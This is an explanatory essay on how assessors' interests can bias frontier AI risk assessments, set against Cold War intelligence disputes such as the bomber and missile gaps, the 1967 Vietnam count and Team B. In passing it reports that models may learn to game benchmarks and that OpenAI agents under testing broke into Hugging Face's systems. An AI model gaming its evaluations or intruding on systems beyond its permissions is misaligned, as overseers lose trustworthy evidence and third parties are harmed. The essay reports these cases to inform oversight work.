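# Keeping AI risk assessments independent of the assessors' interests

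## How can an assessor's interests distort a risk assessment?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, built by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An AI risk assessment is a reasoned judgement of how likely such a model is to cause a harm and how severe the harm would be. The model might help a criminal break into a computer network, or do something damaging that nobody asked for. Companies use these assessments to decide whether to release a model, and governments have begun to use them when writing rules. Many of the people qualified to make these assessments stand to gain or lose from the result.

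That difficulty is much older than AI. For decades, intelligence analysts have judged how dangerous foreign enemies are from little evidence, for governments that often already had a policy in mind. They sometimes exaggerated or played down the threat, and much of the vocabulary for discussing biased assessment comes from the disputes that followed.

### Who assesses frontier AI

Four kinds of group assess AI risks. The AI companies' own teams have the most information. They run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, and write risk reports, which are the company's published accounts of its models' dangers and its safeguards. The executives who must decide whether to release a model read these reports first. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the companies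 also largely decide what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret the results.

Outside evaluators are separate organisations that test a company's models or review its claims. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it invites them because publishing some safety evidence would help attackers or competitors. The evaluators examine that evidence and publish their conclusions instead. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly queried a model through an external interface before its release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The nonprofit METR has gone further by writing its own risk report, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.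 A law that Illinois adopted in July 2026 requires large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028.

Governments have their own testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It exists to give governments first-hand knowledge of what AI models can do, and it also shares its findings with developers. Its article *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the name change, lists the institute's main concerns as misuse (in chemistry, biology and hacking), effects on society, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards. The institute's staff declined to certify any system as safe because they thought the science was too young.

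Expert panels mostly weigh other people's evidence. The largest, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members. It released a preliminary report in July 2026 to give member states a shared evidence base, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

### Assessing and deciding

If a model does well on tests of finding software flaws, judging the risk still requires working out who would use that ability, against whom, and what obstacles they would face. The British institute calls this step risk modelling, and its staff write that they cannot turn evaluation results into risk assessments without it.

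A risk assessment is separate from the decision it informs. Two executives can agree that a model carries a 5% chance of a serious accident and still reasonably disagree about releasing it, because they value the benefits differently. An assessor distorts their decision by guessing what they would do with 5% and reporting 1% or 20% instead to steer them. The executives then weigh the benefits against a number that already reflects the assessor's own view of whether the benefits justify the risk.

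The two jobs can be kept separate without isolating the people who do them. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) recounts a long argument about this among American intelligence analysts. Sherman Kent, who founded the modern profession in the United States, wanted analysts to keep their distance from policymakers. Decades later, Robert Gates warned that nobody reads analysis detached from the questions policymakers face. Curlee, a former CIA analyst, thinks the two groups should exchange questions and information freely, without policymakers' preferred conclusions reaching the analysts.

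### Inflation, deflation and politicization

Threat inflation is stating a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence supports. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, a study of the American debate before the Iraq war, offers four signs that separate it from ordinary caution:

- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible;
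- worst-case claims on many questions that have little to do with each other;
- an easier standard of proof for alarming evidence than for reassuring evidence;
- circular argument, in which hostile intentions prove the weapons and the weapons prove the intentions.

The pattern of errors across unrelated questions is perhaps the most useful of these. Honest mistakes should fall in different directions, so chance is a poor explanation when every error falls in the same direction.

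Threat deflation, stating a danger as smaller or less certain than the evidence supports, has the same signs as threat inflation, but in reverse. For example, a company can use circular reasoning to conclude that its models are safe, trusting its tests because the models behave well and believing the models behave well because they pass the tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to game the benchmarks.

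Both definitions depend on what disinterested people would conclude from the evidence, which is an unreliable standard for frontier AI. Cotra finds no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, so the range of plausible answers is wide. Disinterested people are also scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, notes that many experts in the field hold shares in the companies.

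Politicization means bending an assessment toward what its users or authors want. An essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) distinguishes direct pressure, where someone bullies analysts into an answer, from indirect signals about which answers will be rewarded. Curlee describes direct pressure in Baghdad in 2005, when a general sat down at Curlee's laptop shortly before a call with the president and edited the briefing, changing "minimal progress" to "progress" and removing a graph of rising attacks. Indirect signals are harder to prove because nobody issues an order. A policymaker may send the same question back three times, or stop inviting an analyst who gave an unwelcome answer. An analyst who gives in may sincerely feel persuaded. Accusations of politicization also need care, because analysts and policymakers often make them against each other when they merely disagree.

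### Bias without lies

An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sorts explanations of mistaken threat assessments into misperception and dishonesty, and notes that scholars have mostly studied misperception. Much of the distortion caused by interests falls somewhere between the two, where the assessor believes every sentence but would have written different ones under different incentives. Kaufmann quotes an American official who said of the claims about Iraqi weapons that "we were not lying" and that "it was just a matter of emphasis".

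Whoever chooses the question can shape an assessment's result before anyone gathers evidence. In January 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council, the senior analytic body of the US intelligence agencies, whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang to invade the United States. According to Curlee, who passed on the request, its wording matched almost exactly the condition for using a 1798 law on enemy aliens, so a yes would have provided legal support for using that law. The council answered no. In AI, companies mostly choose the questions, and a company that commissions tests for bioweapons knowledge but none for deception will get a truthful report that doesn't cover deception.

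An assessor's interests can also distort an assessment through the standard of proof. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. That finding is a pass if critics must show that the models crossed the threshold, but not if the company must show that they didn't, so whoever assigns the burden of proof partly determines the verdict. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI tried to avoid assigning it in a brief on how OpenAI's agents, during testing in the summer of 2026, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026),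 stresses that the panel neither predicts a severe loss of control nor counts the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

When an interested party chooses which evidence to publish, the choice matters even if the party has a decent reason for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had a contractual right to remove information before publication, and explained that the material could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but the public still cannot check how the conclusions follow from the evidence. Such a right does not always change what is published. Anthropic had the power to veto or cut an earlier METR review but removed nothing from it, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes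 (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

The general in Baghdad changed the wording by deleting one adjective. Changing how an assessment expresses confidence can also make a risk look larger or smaller. An assessor who deletes "we judge" presents a guess about an enemy's arsenal as a fact, while one who writes "we found no evidence of danger" after a brief look reassures readers without knowing whether the danger exists.

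Timing can distort a risk assessment. The British institute's quickest tier of testing is automated and takes one to two weeks, including the write-up, while its deepest tier can take several weeks for testing alone. Its staff have little confidence that quick tests reveal the full extent of a model's abilities. An evaluator with a week before launch will therefore tend to understate those abilities, even if nobody deliberately distorts the results. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have demanded very short turnarounds. Publication can also make an error harder to correct. The FPRI essay argues that agencies avoid revisiting a bold public claim because revising it would amount to admitting they were wrong. Early release can also amplify a warning. The UN panel released its brief unedited as world leaders gathered in New York, which is a legitimate way to reach an audience but also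 what a body intent on raising alarm would do.

### The interests at work

Money seems the simplest interest. It can make AI look safer, as people usually assume, but it can also make AI look more dangerous. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic conceded when announcing the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. A company selling a model wants it to look powerful as well as harmless, and Curi (2026) writes in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that parts of today's evaluation practice grew out of efforts to market new models' abilities. The same sales motive that favours a lenient safety test also favours a high score on a hacking test, which makes the model look more dangerous.

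Assessors who want to keep their access have a reason to report what the people granting it want to hear, which can push a risk estimate up or down. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who fears not being invited back without a glowing report. An AI company about to launch a product presumably hopes for a low risk estimate, but before the Iraq war, analysts who wanted to be heard in Washington had reason to give a high one.

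An assessor's career interests can also bias an assessment in either direction. Bak-Coleman points to METR's disclosure that one evaluator on its Anthropic assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, which gives that person a reason to be lenient. The acting chair of the National Intelligence Council faced the opposite pressure. By Curlee's account, an aide to the director of national intelligence pressed the chair to "rethink" the finding that made the threat from the Venezuelan gang look smaller, and the director removed the chair for standing by it. The administration says it was restoring objectivity to agencies that others had turned into political weapons.

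An organization's mission shapes what its staff hope to find. The British institute's job is to measure abilities that may pose risks, and finding none for a year would make its funding harder to justify. Its staff also describe it as a constructive partner to the developers, who may not welcome findings of risk. Neither fact shows that the institute has distorted a result.

Loyalty to a policy can lead an assessor to overstate or understate a threat, depending on the circumstances. Supporters of invading Iraq had reason to exaggerate the threat it posed. In 1967, during the Vietnam War, General William Westmoreland lowered the estimates of enemy strength to show progress, over the objections of the CIA analyst Samuel Adams. Loyalty to a movement is at issue in AI. Curi reports that critics fault some evaluators, including people at METR, for being close both to AI companies and to effective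 altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers and counts AI catastrophe among its main concerns. Closeness to the movement would suggest that they overstate the risks, and closeness to the companies that they understate them. METR says that it takes no money from frontier labs, and AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small.

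### What a verdict is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a known bias should change a reader's mind. The numbers here are invented. Take 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, so that the chance of danger before any assessment is 10%. A neutral assessor calls 90% of the safe models "low risk" and, by mistake, 20% of the dangerous ones. That makes 810 safe models and 20 dangerous ones with a reassuring verdict, and the chance that a "low risk" model is dangerous is 20 out of 830:

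P(dangerous | "low risk") = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.83 ≈ 2.4%

A deflating assessor calls 98% of safe models and 70% of dangerous ones "low risk". Of the 952 models it calls "low risk", 70 are dangerous, or 7.4%, so a reader who started with an estimate of 10% has learned very little. For comparison, the table also includes an inflating assessor, who calls half of the safe models and 98% of the dangerous ones "high risk".

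| Assessor | Chance of danger after "low risk" | Chance of danger after "high risk" | Dangerous models passed, of 100 | Safe models flagged, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.4% | 47% | 20 | 90 |
| Deflating | 7.4% | 62.5% | 70 | 18 |
| Inflating | 0.4% | 17.9% | 2 | 450 |

A finding is stronger evidence when it goes against the assessor's interest. An alarm from the deflating assessor warrants 62.5% confidence, compared with 47% for an alarm from the neutral assessor. Likewise, reassurance from an assessor who habitually inflates risk is more credible than reassurance from a neutral one.

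More credible alarms do not make a biased assessor a good one to have. The deflating assessor's alarms are so credible partly because they are so rare, and it raised none for 70 dangerous models. The rule also assumes that the assessor's interest raises the threshold for an alarm, so that weak alarms drop out before strong ones. In the example, false alarms fall to a fifth of the neutral rate, while true alarms fall to three-eighths. If an assessor instead suppressed half of its alarms at random, the remaining ones would have a 47% chance of being right, the same as a neutral assessor's.

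Readers can correct for an assessor's interest only if they know what it is. A reader who thinks the assessor who understates risk is neutral will believe 2.4% when the right figure is 7.4%. A reader who can't tell which of the two assessors wrote the report, and thinks each equally likely, should estimate about 5%. For the same reason, a reader who believes the METR critics about both ties doesn't know in which direction to correct.

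Disclosure rules supply the missing information if they include the right questions. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has a standard with a question about employment. As Bak-Coleman quotes it, the question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous 48 months. For the Anthropic assessment, METR could truthfully answer "No" to the forum's question while one of its evaluators was discussing a job at Anthropic. Readers can correct for that only because METR also disclosed the talks.

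## Why did Cold War threat estimates err in both directions?

Cold War threat estimates make good test cases because historians can compare each agency's declassified forecasts with what the Soviet Union actually built. Many of these forecasts come from National Intelligence Estimates, the US intelligence agencies' joint judgements, in which agencies may record dissents. In the 1950s the Air Force, Army and Navy each had an intelligence staff that contributed to these estimates. The three services also competed for the same defence budget, and the kind of threat the Soviet Union posed affected which service got the money.

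### The bomber gap

The first dispute was over how many Soviet bombers would be able to reach the United States by about 1960. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection published by the CIA, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan on what went wrong. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bisons, the new Soviet long-range jet bomber, and Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft had probably flown past repeatedly in different formations, though Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed this.

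The analysts then projected future production. They estimated the Moscow factory's floor space from captured German aerial photographs and used a formula from American aircraft companies for how quickly output grows with practice. They also assumed two shifts of workers and a second factory that nobody had seen. The 1956 estimate predicted 500 long-range bombers within four or five years, and at one point the Air Force expected 600 to 800 Bisons alone. American targeting studies had separately concluded that an attack on the United States would take about 500 bombers. The analysts assumed Moscow was planning such an attack, so the match made them more confident in their estimate.

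A CIA team under the economist Edward Proctor used the numbers painted on the Bison bombers' tails to estimate production at about half the Air Force's figure. The Air Force assumed that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten. Proctor's team found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings showed that numbers 24 and 31 were built about as far apart in time as numbers 22 and 24, which left no time to build the missing planes, so the batches had to be of five. The Air Force, which stood to gain a larger bomber fleet from a high count, replied that the sample was too small. Army intelligence, whose service stood to lose money to that fleet, sided with the CIA.

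In June and July 1956 the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, made five flights over the Soviet Union. The photographs disproved the Air Force's claim that almost 100 Bison bombers already existed, according to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*. But aerial photographs can't show what a factory will build three years later, and the 1957 estimate still projected 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers for 1960. The 1958 estimate cut that to 100 to 200, according to *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son and aide. The Soviet Union built only about 125 Bisons in all.

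### The missile gap

Kaplan thinks the agencies gave up the bomber forecast so easily because they had found a replacement. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, weeks after testing an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). An estimate the next month predicted that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence had essentially reused the number from the bomber forecast for ICBMs.

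By the summer of 1958, CIA scientists had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made America's Atlas missile, told CIA director Allen Dulles that the true number must be much higher. American engineers needed at least 20 tests before they could rely on a missile, so six tests didn't fit the forecast that the Soviets would have hundreds of missiles in a few years. His argument was good, but the forecast was wrong. A committee under an Air Force colonel looked for the extra tests and found none.

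By August 1960 the agencies were so divided that their joint estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes. The forecasts below are from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the actual numbers are from a CIA history in Bird and Bird.

| Soviet ICBMs on launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force forecast | 200 | 700 |
| CIA forecast | 150 | 400 |
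| Army and Navy forecast | 50 | 200 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 91 |

The order of the forecasts matches the agencies' interests. The Air Force wanted a large missile force of its own. The Army and Navy were competing with it for money, and the Navy was also building submarines whose missiles would be hard to destroy in a surprise attack. The CIA had no weapons to buy, but its analysts were keen to gain standing in a field that the armed services had kept to themselves.

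Colleagues knew about these interests and corrected for them, but in doing so most of them dismissed the Army and Navy's low forecast, which was the closest to the truth. According to Kaplan, few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the low figures seriously, partly because the budget motive was so obvious. The figures were also easier to dismiss because the Navy's intelligence chief had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb.

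To settle the question, analysts had to prove that missiles were absent, which took far more evidence than finding one would have. The U-2 had photographed only part of the country when the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960, ending the flights. In August, the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights. As coverage grew, analysts could rule out more of the suspected missile sites. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, also reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing.

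In September 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet ICBM force at 10 to 25 launchers. The first Soviet ICBM had turned out to be a poor weapon because its fuel could not stay in the missile for long and each site needed enormous support facilities. So the Soviets had deployed only a few and concentrated on better models. The Air Force still dissented, predicting a faster build-up.

### Vietnam and the lower count

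In the 1967 dispute over enemy strength in Vietnam, the military wanted the lower number. In May, General Westmoreland's command in Saigon put the total in South Vietnam at 292,000, while the CIA thought it was probably about 500,000. Adams, the CIA analyst who fought the lower count, had estimated 600,000. Most of the difference came from the count of irregulars, a category that included guerrillas and part-time village militias.

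The command had been predicting that enemy losses would soon exceed replacements, and a higher count would have undermined that prediction. *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a history by Ford, a former CIA officer, reports that the head of the command's counting section privately believed the 500,000 figure but told a CIA colleague that "our hands are tied" because the total had to stay under 300,000.

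In September the CIA sent George Carver to Saigon to negotiate. Carver cabled home that Westmoreland had evidently ordered the 300,000 ceiling, but four days later accepted most of the command's position. The agreed total was 249,000, with another 85,000 political organisers counted separately and no figure for the irregulars. Richard Helms, by then the CIA's director, had told Carver to reach an agreement, and the more senior officials Carver faced were united against him. The American ambassador warned the White House that the effect would be "devastating" if news leaked that the enemy looked stronger than ever.

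The command had reasons to leave part-time militias out of its count. Evidence about them was thin, and the command's officers thought the militias had little military value. Adding them to the total could also have made readers think that the enemy had grown, when only the counting method had changed. In *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, a study of how leaders treat intelligence, the political scientist Rovner (2008) finds both sides' claims plausible. The CIA's managers also thought that Adams needed to do more research before challenging the command decisively. But the dispute was more than an ordinary disagreement between analysts about whom to count, because the ceiling fixed the answer before anyone had looked at the evidence.

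In January 1968 communist forces launched the Tet Offensive, a series of attacks across South Vietnam. Ford concludes that the agreed estimate of their strength had been considerably too low.

### Underestimating the Soviet build-up

After the missile gap, American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers became too low. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, complained in the 1970s that they had repeatedly fallen short of what the Soviet Union later deployed. Many people blamed the nuclear competition on American exaggeration, which could hardly have driven it if the Americans had been underestimating. *Understanding the Arms Race* (Gray, 1982) reports that Wohlstetter thought the term "arms race" misled as much as it informed.

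The Soviet build-up was large. The Soviet Union had 91 launchers in mid-1963, and the 1972 arms agreement, which counted launchers under construction, set its limit at 1,618. The American limit was 1,054, according to NATO (1973).

Forecasts in the 1970s were again too high. The research note *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes intelligence projections of up to 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had about 2,200, roughly as many as the United States, and was adding about 500 a year. At that pace it would have had about 7,200 ten years later, roughly half the highest projection.

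### Pressure over the SS-9

In 1969 the Nixon administration and the intelligence agencies disagreed about what the SS-9, a large Soviet ICBM, could do and whether Moscow wanted to be able to destroy America's missiles in a first strike. Nixon was asking Congress to pay for a system to shoot down incoming missiles. According to History News Network's *The Appalling Story of the Nixon Administration's Decision to Bully the CIA*, Nixon meant to trade the system away in arms talks but first had to frighten enough members of Congress into approving it.

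In June, Grose reported in the newspaper article *Soviet Nuclear Intentions* that the civilian and military intelligence agencies had agreed on the opposite conclusion, that Moscow was not then seeking a first-strike capability. Helms later removed a disputed passage from an estimate under pressure from the administration. The Senate approved the missile defence system in August by a single vote.

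The CIA had no obvious budget interest in playing down the SS-9, while the administration had an immediate interest in playing it up. Four years later, NATO's paper concluded that there were too few SS-9s of the accurate types to pose a significant threat to America's Minuteman missiles. This supports the analysts' view of what the weapon could do in practice. Soviet intentions were harder to check, and officials were still arguing about them in 1976, when President Gerald Ford's administration let a group of outside hardliners, Team B, write a rival estimate.

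### Do budgets explain the errors?

The simplest explanation is that agencies report whatever will bring them more money. Rovner recounts a similar argument by the historians John Prados and Lawrence Freedman, that the Air Force needed high estimates of Soviet forces to justify its own missiles and bombers and promoted analysts who supplied them. The 1960 forecasts fit this explanation very well. The agencies had much the same evidence, and the one with the most to gain from a large Soviet force predicted the largest.

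Budget interests explain much less of the 1957 forecast. The armed services were already rivals then, yet the estimate of 500 missiles caused no controversy. Howard Stoertz, a CIA estimator, recalled in a 1986 interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting) that the big disagreements did not emerge at the start. Even the Army and Navy, which wanted a low number, later forecast 50 missiles for mid-1961, when the Soviet Union had 4. Budget interests can explain the gap between 50 and 200, but not why the Army and Navy's forecast was also far too high.

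A lack of data probably caused most of that second gap. A *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department shows that analysts based their forecasts partly on calculations of how many missiles Moscow would need for various purposes. With little other evidence, the results of such calculations mostly reflect the assumptions behind them. Khrushchev was also boasting about mass production, and Soviet secrecy made the boast hard to check.

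Analysts' habit of assuming the worst pushed the estimates even higher. Failing to notice preparations for a surprise attack seemed far worse than buying too many missiles, so analysts preferred to err on the high side. That risk was a reason for a president to buy extra missiles, but it didn't justify raising the estimate of how many the enemy had.

Analysts may also have overcorrected after the missile gap. They had good reason to fear another embarrassing overestimate, which might help explain the low forecasts Wohlstetter criticised. The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that this fear influenced them.

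Independent experts also relied on an interested party for some of their evidence. The RAND Corporation, a research institute where Wohlstetter then worked, depended on the Air Force for money and, after 1958, for its intelligence figures. RAND's strategists tested their conclusions by assuming that the Soviet Union attacked with only 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. They thought these lower figures were more than cautious enough, according to Kaplan, and did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

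Vietnam is the hardest case for the budget explanation. Westmoreland was asking for more troops, and a higher enemy count would have strongly supported his request. But Robert Komer, a senior official in Saigon, worried that a higher count would cause trouble because it would arrive at the same time as the request. The command had a stronger interest in showing that its strategy was working than in justifying more troops. If the budget explanation were broadened to include reputation, it could explain a high or low count equally well, so it would no longer predict which to expect.

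### When leaders press for agreement

Rovner looks at the leaders who use intelligence. Presidents can ignore an estimate they dislike, but Rovner argues that they sometimes risk a scandal by trying to change one because they need it to persuade other people. Intelligence agencies have secret information, which makes their support unusually convincing, and visible dissent from them makes the president's case less convincing.

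Rovner argues that leaders pressure intelligence agencies when they have publicly committed to a controversial policy and some domestic group is strong enough to damage that policy or their careers. The pressure becomes more direct as the commitment and the opposition grow. His theory doesn't predict whether the estimate will be too high or too low, because that depends on which answer supports the policy.

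President Lyndon Johnson's administration responded differently to two intelligence estimates on Vietnam. In 1964 government estimators challenged the domino theory, the idea that neighbouring countries would fall to communism if South Vietnam did. The administration ignored them. It had not yet firmly committed itself to a policy in Vietnam and faced no powerful opposition. By 1967 it was defending a bloody war against an antiwar movement and a restless Congress, and it pressed the CIA to accept the lower count of enemy forces.

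The CIA had also changed directors in between. Johnson was distant from John McCone, the director in 1964, but Helms regularly attended high-level policy discussions, so closeness to the president could also explain the difference. The SS-9 dispute helps separate the two explanations. Nixon distrusted the CIA and disliked Helms, so if closeness were the explanation, the White House should have ignored the agency, but it pressured the agency instead.

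Rovner tests the theory on only six cases, including the British and American assessments of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. Leaders manipulated intelligence in five of the six, leaving 1964 as the only contrast. Rovner also had to judge how strong each commitment and each opposition was while knowing how the episode ended.

Distortion can also begin inside an agency. In February 1963 McCone, who had been pessimistic about Vietnam the year before, rejected a gloomy draft estimate and told its writers to consult senior policymakers. The draft warned of "very great weaknesses" on the South Vietnamese side. Ford quotes the final version: "Communist progress has been blunted".

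The missile gap also fits Rovner's theory poorly in another respect. By early 1960, an election year, President Dwight Eisenhower's administration was publicly denying that there was a gap, and Democrats in Congress were attacking it. Both of Rovner's conditions seem to have been present, and a lower Soviet forecast would have suited the White House. When Dulles presented a lower forecast to the Senate that January, Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed from what Moscow could build to what it probably would build. Dulles replied that the CIA had better evidence about Soviet plans. The senators had reason to be suspicious, but even the lower forecast proved far too high.

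## What did the 1976 Team B exercise show about rival teams?

In 1976, the US government invited a group of outsiders, called Team B, to review its secret evidence about the Soviet Union and challenge the official estimates. This is the best-known case of competitive analysis, in which two or more teams assess the same question separately so that others can compare their conclusions. A rival team is supposed to catch the first team's biases. Team B caught some, but it had strong biases of its own, and several of its forecasts were badly wrong.

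### From complaint to approval

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of business leaders, retired officers and scientists, reviewed the agencies' work for the White House. Its members worried, as Wohlstetter did, that the agencies kept underestimating Soviet missile forces. In August 1975 the board's chairman asked President Gerald Ford to order a competitive analysis, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978).

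William Colby, then director of the CIA, refused. He told Ford that an improvised outside group could hardly produce a more thorough assessment than the agencies, and suggested that the board first study an estimate already under way. George Carver, who had negotiated the Vietnam count, objected that the board members pushing hardest, Edward Teller and John Foster, disagreed with the existing estimates, so they might seem to want a second organisation with conclusions "more compatible with their thinking". Anne Cahn, a former arms control official, obtained the documents and described them in an article reprinted in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Evaluation of the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Triad* (1994).

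Colby ordered an internal review of the CIA's record instead. Pipes (1986) reports in *Team B* that the board's executive secretary later recalled the review as too damning to dispute. By then George H. W. Bush had replaced Colby. Bush's senior analysts opposed the exercise, but he approved it on 26 May 1976 with the note "Let her fly!!"

Ford was then fighting Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination, and Reagan accused the administration of being soft on Moscow. Cahn sees the exercise as a concession to Reagan's wing of the party. The board made its request months before the primaries, so its worry was probably genuine, but the approval came in the middle of them.

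### Choosing the members

Bush and the board set up three B teams. One studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, another studied the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs, and the third studied what the Soviet Union wanted its nuclear forces for. "Team B" now usually means the third team, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia.

The CIA offered Pipes a list of candidates, mostly officers and defence scientists. He chose two of them and proposed nine others, and the agency accepted seven of those nine. They included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence; Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency; and Paul Wolfowitz, a young arms control official. Pipes insists that the CIA ran the search, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the advisory board took an active part.

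Nobody disputes that Team B's members were chosen for their views. The team's own report, which the CIA later declassified as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that they were "deliberately selected" for taking a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The team's question was slanted in the same direction, since it was asked whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and more threatening than the official estimates suggested. When Pipes asked whether the panel should act as judge or advocate, officials told him to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the estimate.

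Team A consisted of the analysts from several agencies who were already writing that year's National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet nuclear forces. Their views varied widely, and they were not really a team. Both sides worked from the same raw intelligence, though Team B had to read the most sensitive material at CIA headquarters. Team B had at most twelve weeks, and its members admitted that this was too little time.

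### The confrontation and the leaks

The two sides exchanged drafts in late October and met on 5 November. Pipes recalls that one question left a young CIA analyst open-mouthed and unable to answer. *Team B Intelligence Coups* (Mitchell, 2006) reports that Sidney Graybeal, a CIA official, compared the meeting to a high-school football team playing the Washington Redskins. The Senate committee blamed the agencies for sending relatively junior specialists against prestigious and articulate opponents.

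Accounts differ on how the confrontation affected the official estimate. When both sides briefed the advisory board on 2 December, Pipes was astonished to hear Team A agree with Team B on every essential point, and he suspects that Bush had ordered revisions. Stansfield Turner, Bush's successor, thought that the CIA's analysts had instead taken extreme positions in self-defence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence rejected a press claim that Team B had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees". Even if the estimate did change, that wouldn't do much to show that Team B had persuaded the analysts, because they might have made the same edits out of humiliation.

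The exercise was meant to stay secret, but the *Boston Globe* described Team B's work on 20 October, two weeks before the presidential election and before the two teams had confronted each other. The *New York Times* put the story on its front page on 26 December, shortly before Jimmy Carter, who had promised to cut the defence budget and negotiate an arms treaty, took office.

The Senate committee could not establish who was responsible for the leaks. Richard Lehman, a senior CIA official, later accused Team B's members of "leaking all over the place". But Pipes said that Lehman had encouraged him to talk to the *Times* reporter, who had already interviewed Bush.

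### What Team B claimed

Team B mainly accused the estimators of mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an opponent reasons as you would in their place. Many American planners thought nuclear weapons were useful only for deterring an attack, since a nuclear war would destroy both sides. Team B argued that the estimators had assumed Moscow agreed, and that they had relied on photographs and electronic signals while paying too little attention to what Soviet officers and leaders wrote for each other. Team B read those writings as showing that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war and were seeking superiority. It warned that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

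The estimators' record gave this criticism some support. In the mid-1960s they judged that the Soviet Union did not aim to match America's intercontinental forces, but it later built more ICBMs than the United States had.

Team B also accused the estimators of letting politics make their estimates more reassuring. In 1967 the estimators had said that cost would limit Soviet missile defences. A year later, they gave cost much less weight and predicted heavy spending unless the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits. By 1971 they no longer mentioned cost when discussing the programme. Team B found no new evidence behind these changes, which coincided with changes in American policy on missile defence and arms control. It called this "a strong circumstantial case", which seems a fair description, since analysts can also change their minds for reasons they don't write down.

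### How the claims held up

Team B expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The actual number was 235, according to Cahn. Team B had also cited photographs of a growing factory as a sign that production might go even higher. Air Force analysts had similarly extrapolated from factory floor space in the 1950s.

Team B was also wrong about the Soviet economy. It wrote that civilian needs had not yet limited Soviet nuclear forces and were unlikely to do so in the foreseeable future. The CIA had recently raised its estimate of Soviet military spending from 6–8% of national output to 11–13%, and Team B took the higher figure as proof that the military came first. But as Cahn points out, the revision meant that Soviet industry was using far more resources than the CIA had thought to make the same number of tanks and missiles, which was a weakness. Robert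 Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, testified in 1983 that Soviet weapons purchases had been almost flat from 1976 to 1981.

Some of Team B's evidence about Soviet thinking was also weak. To show that Russian military thought was aggressive, the team cited an eighteenth-century manual whose title it translated as the "science of conquest". Raymond Garthoff, a scholar of Soviet policy, pointed out that the title means the science of winning, which every army studies.

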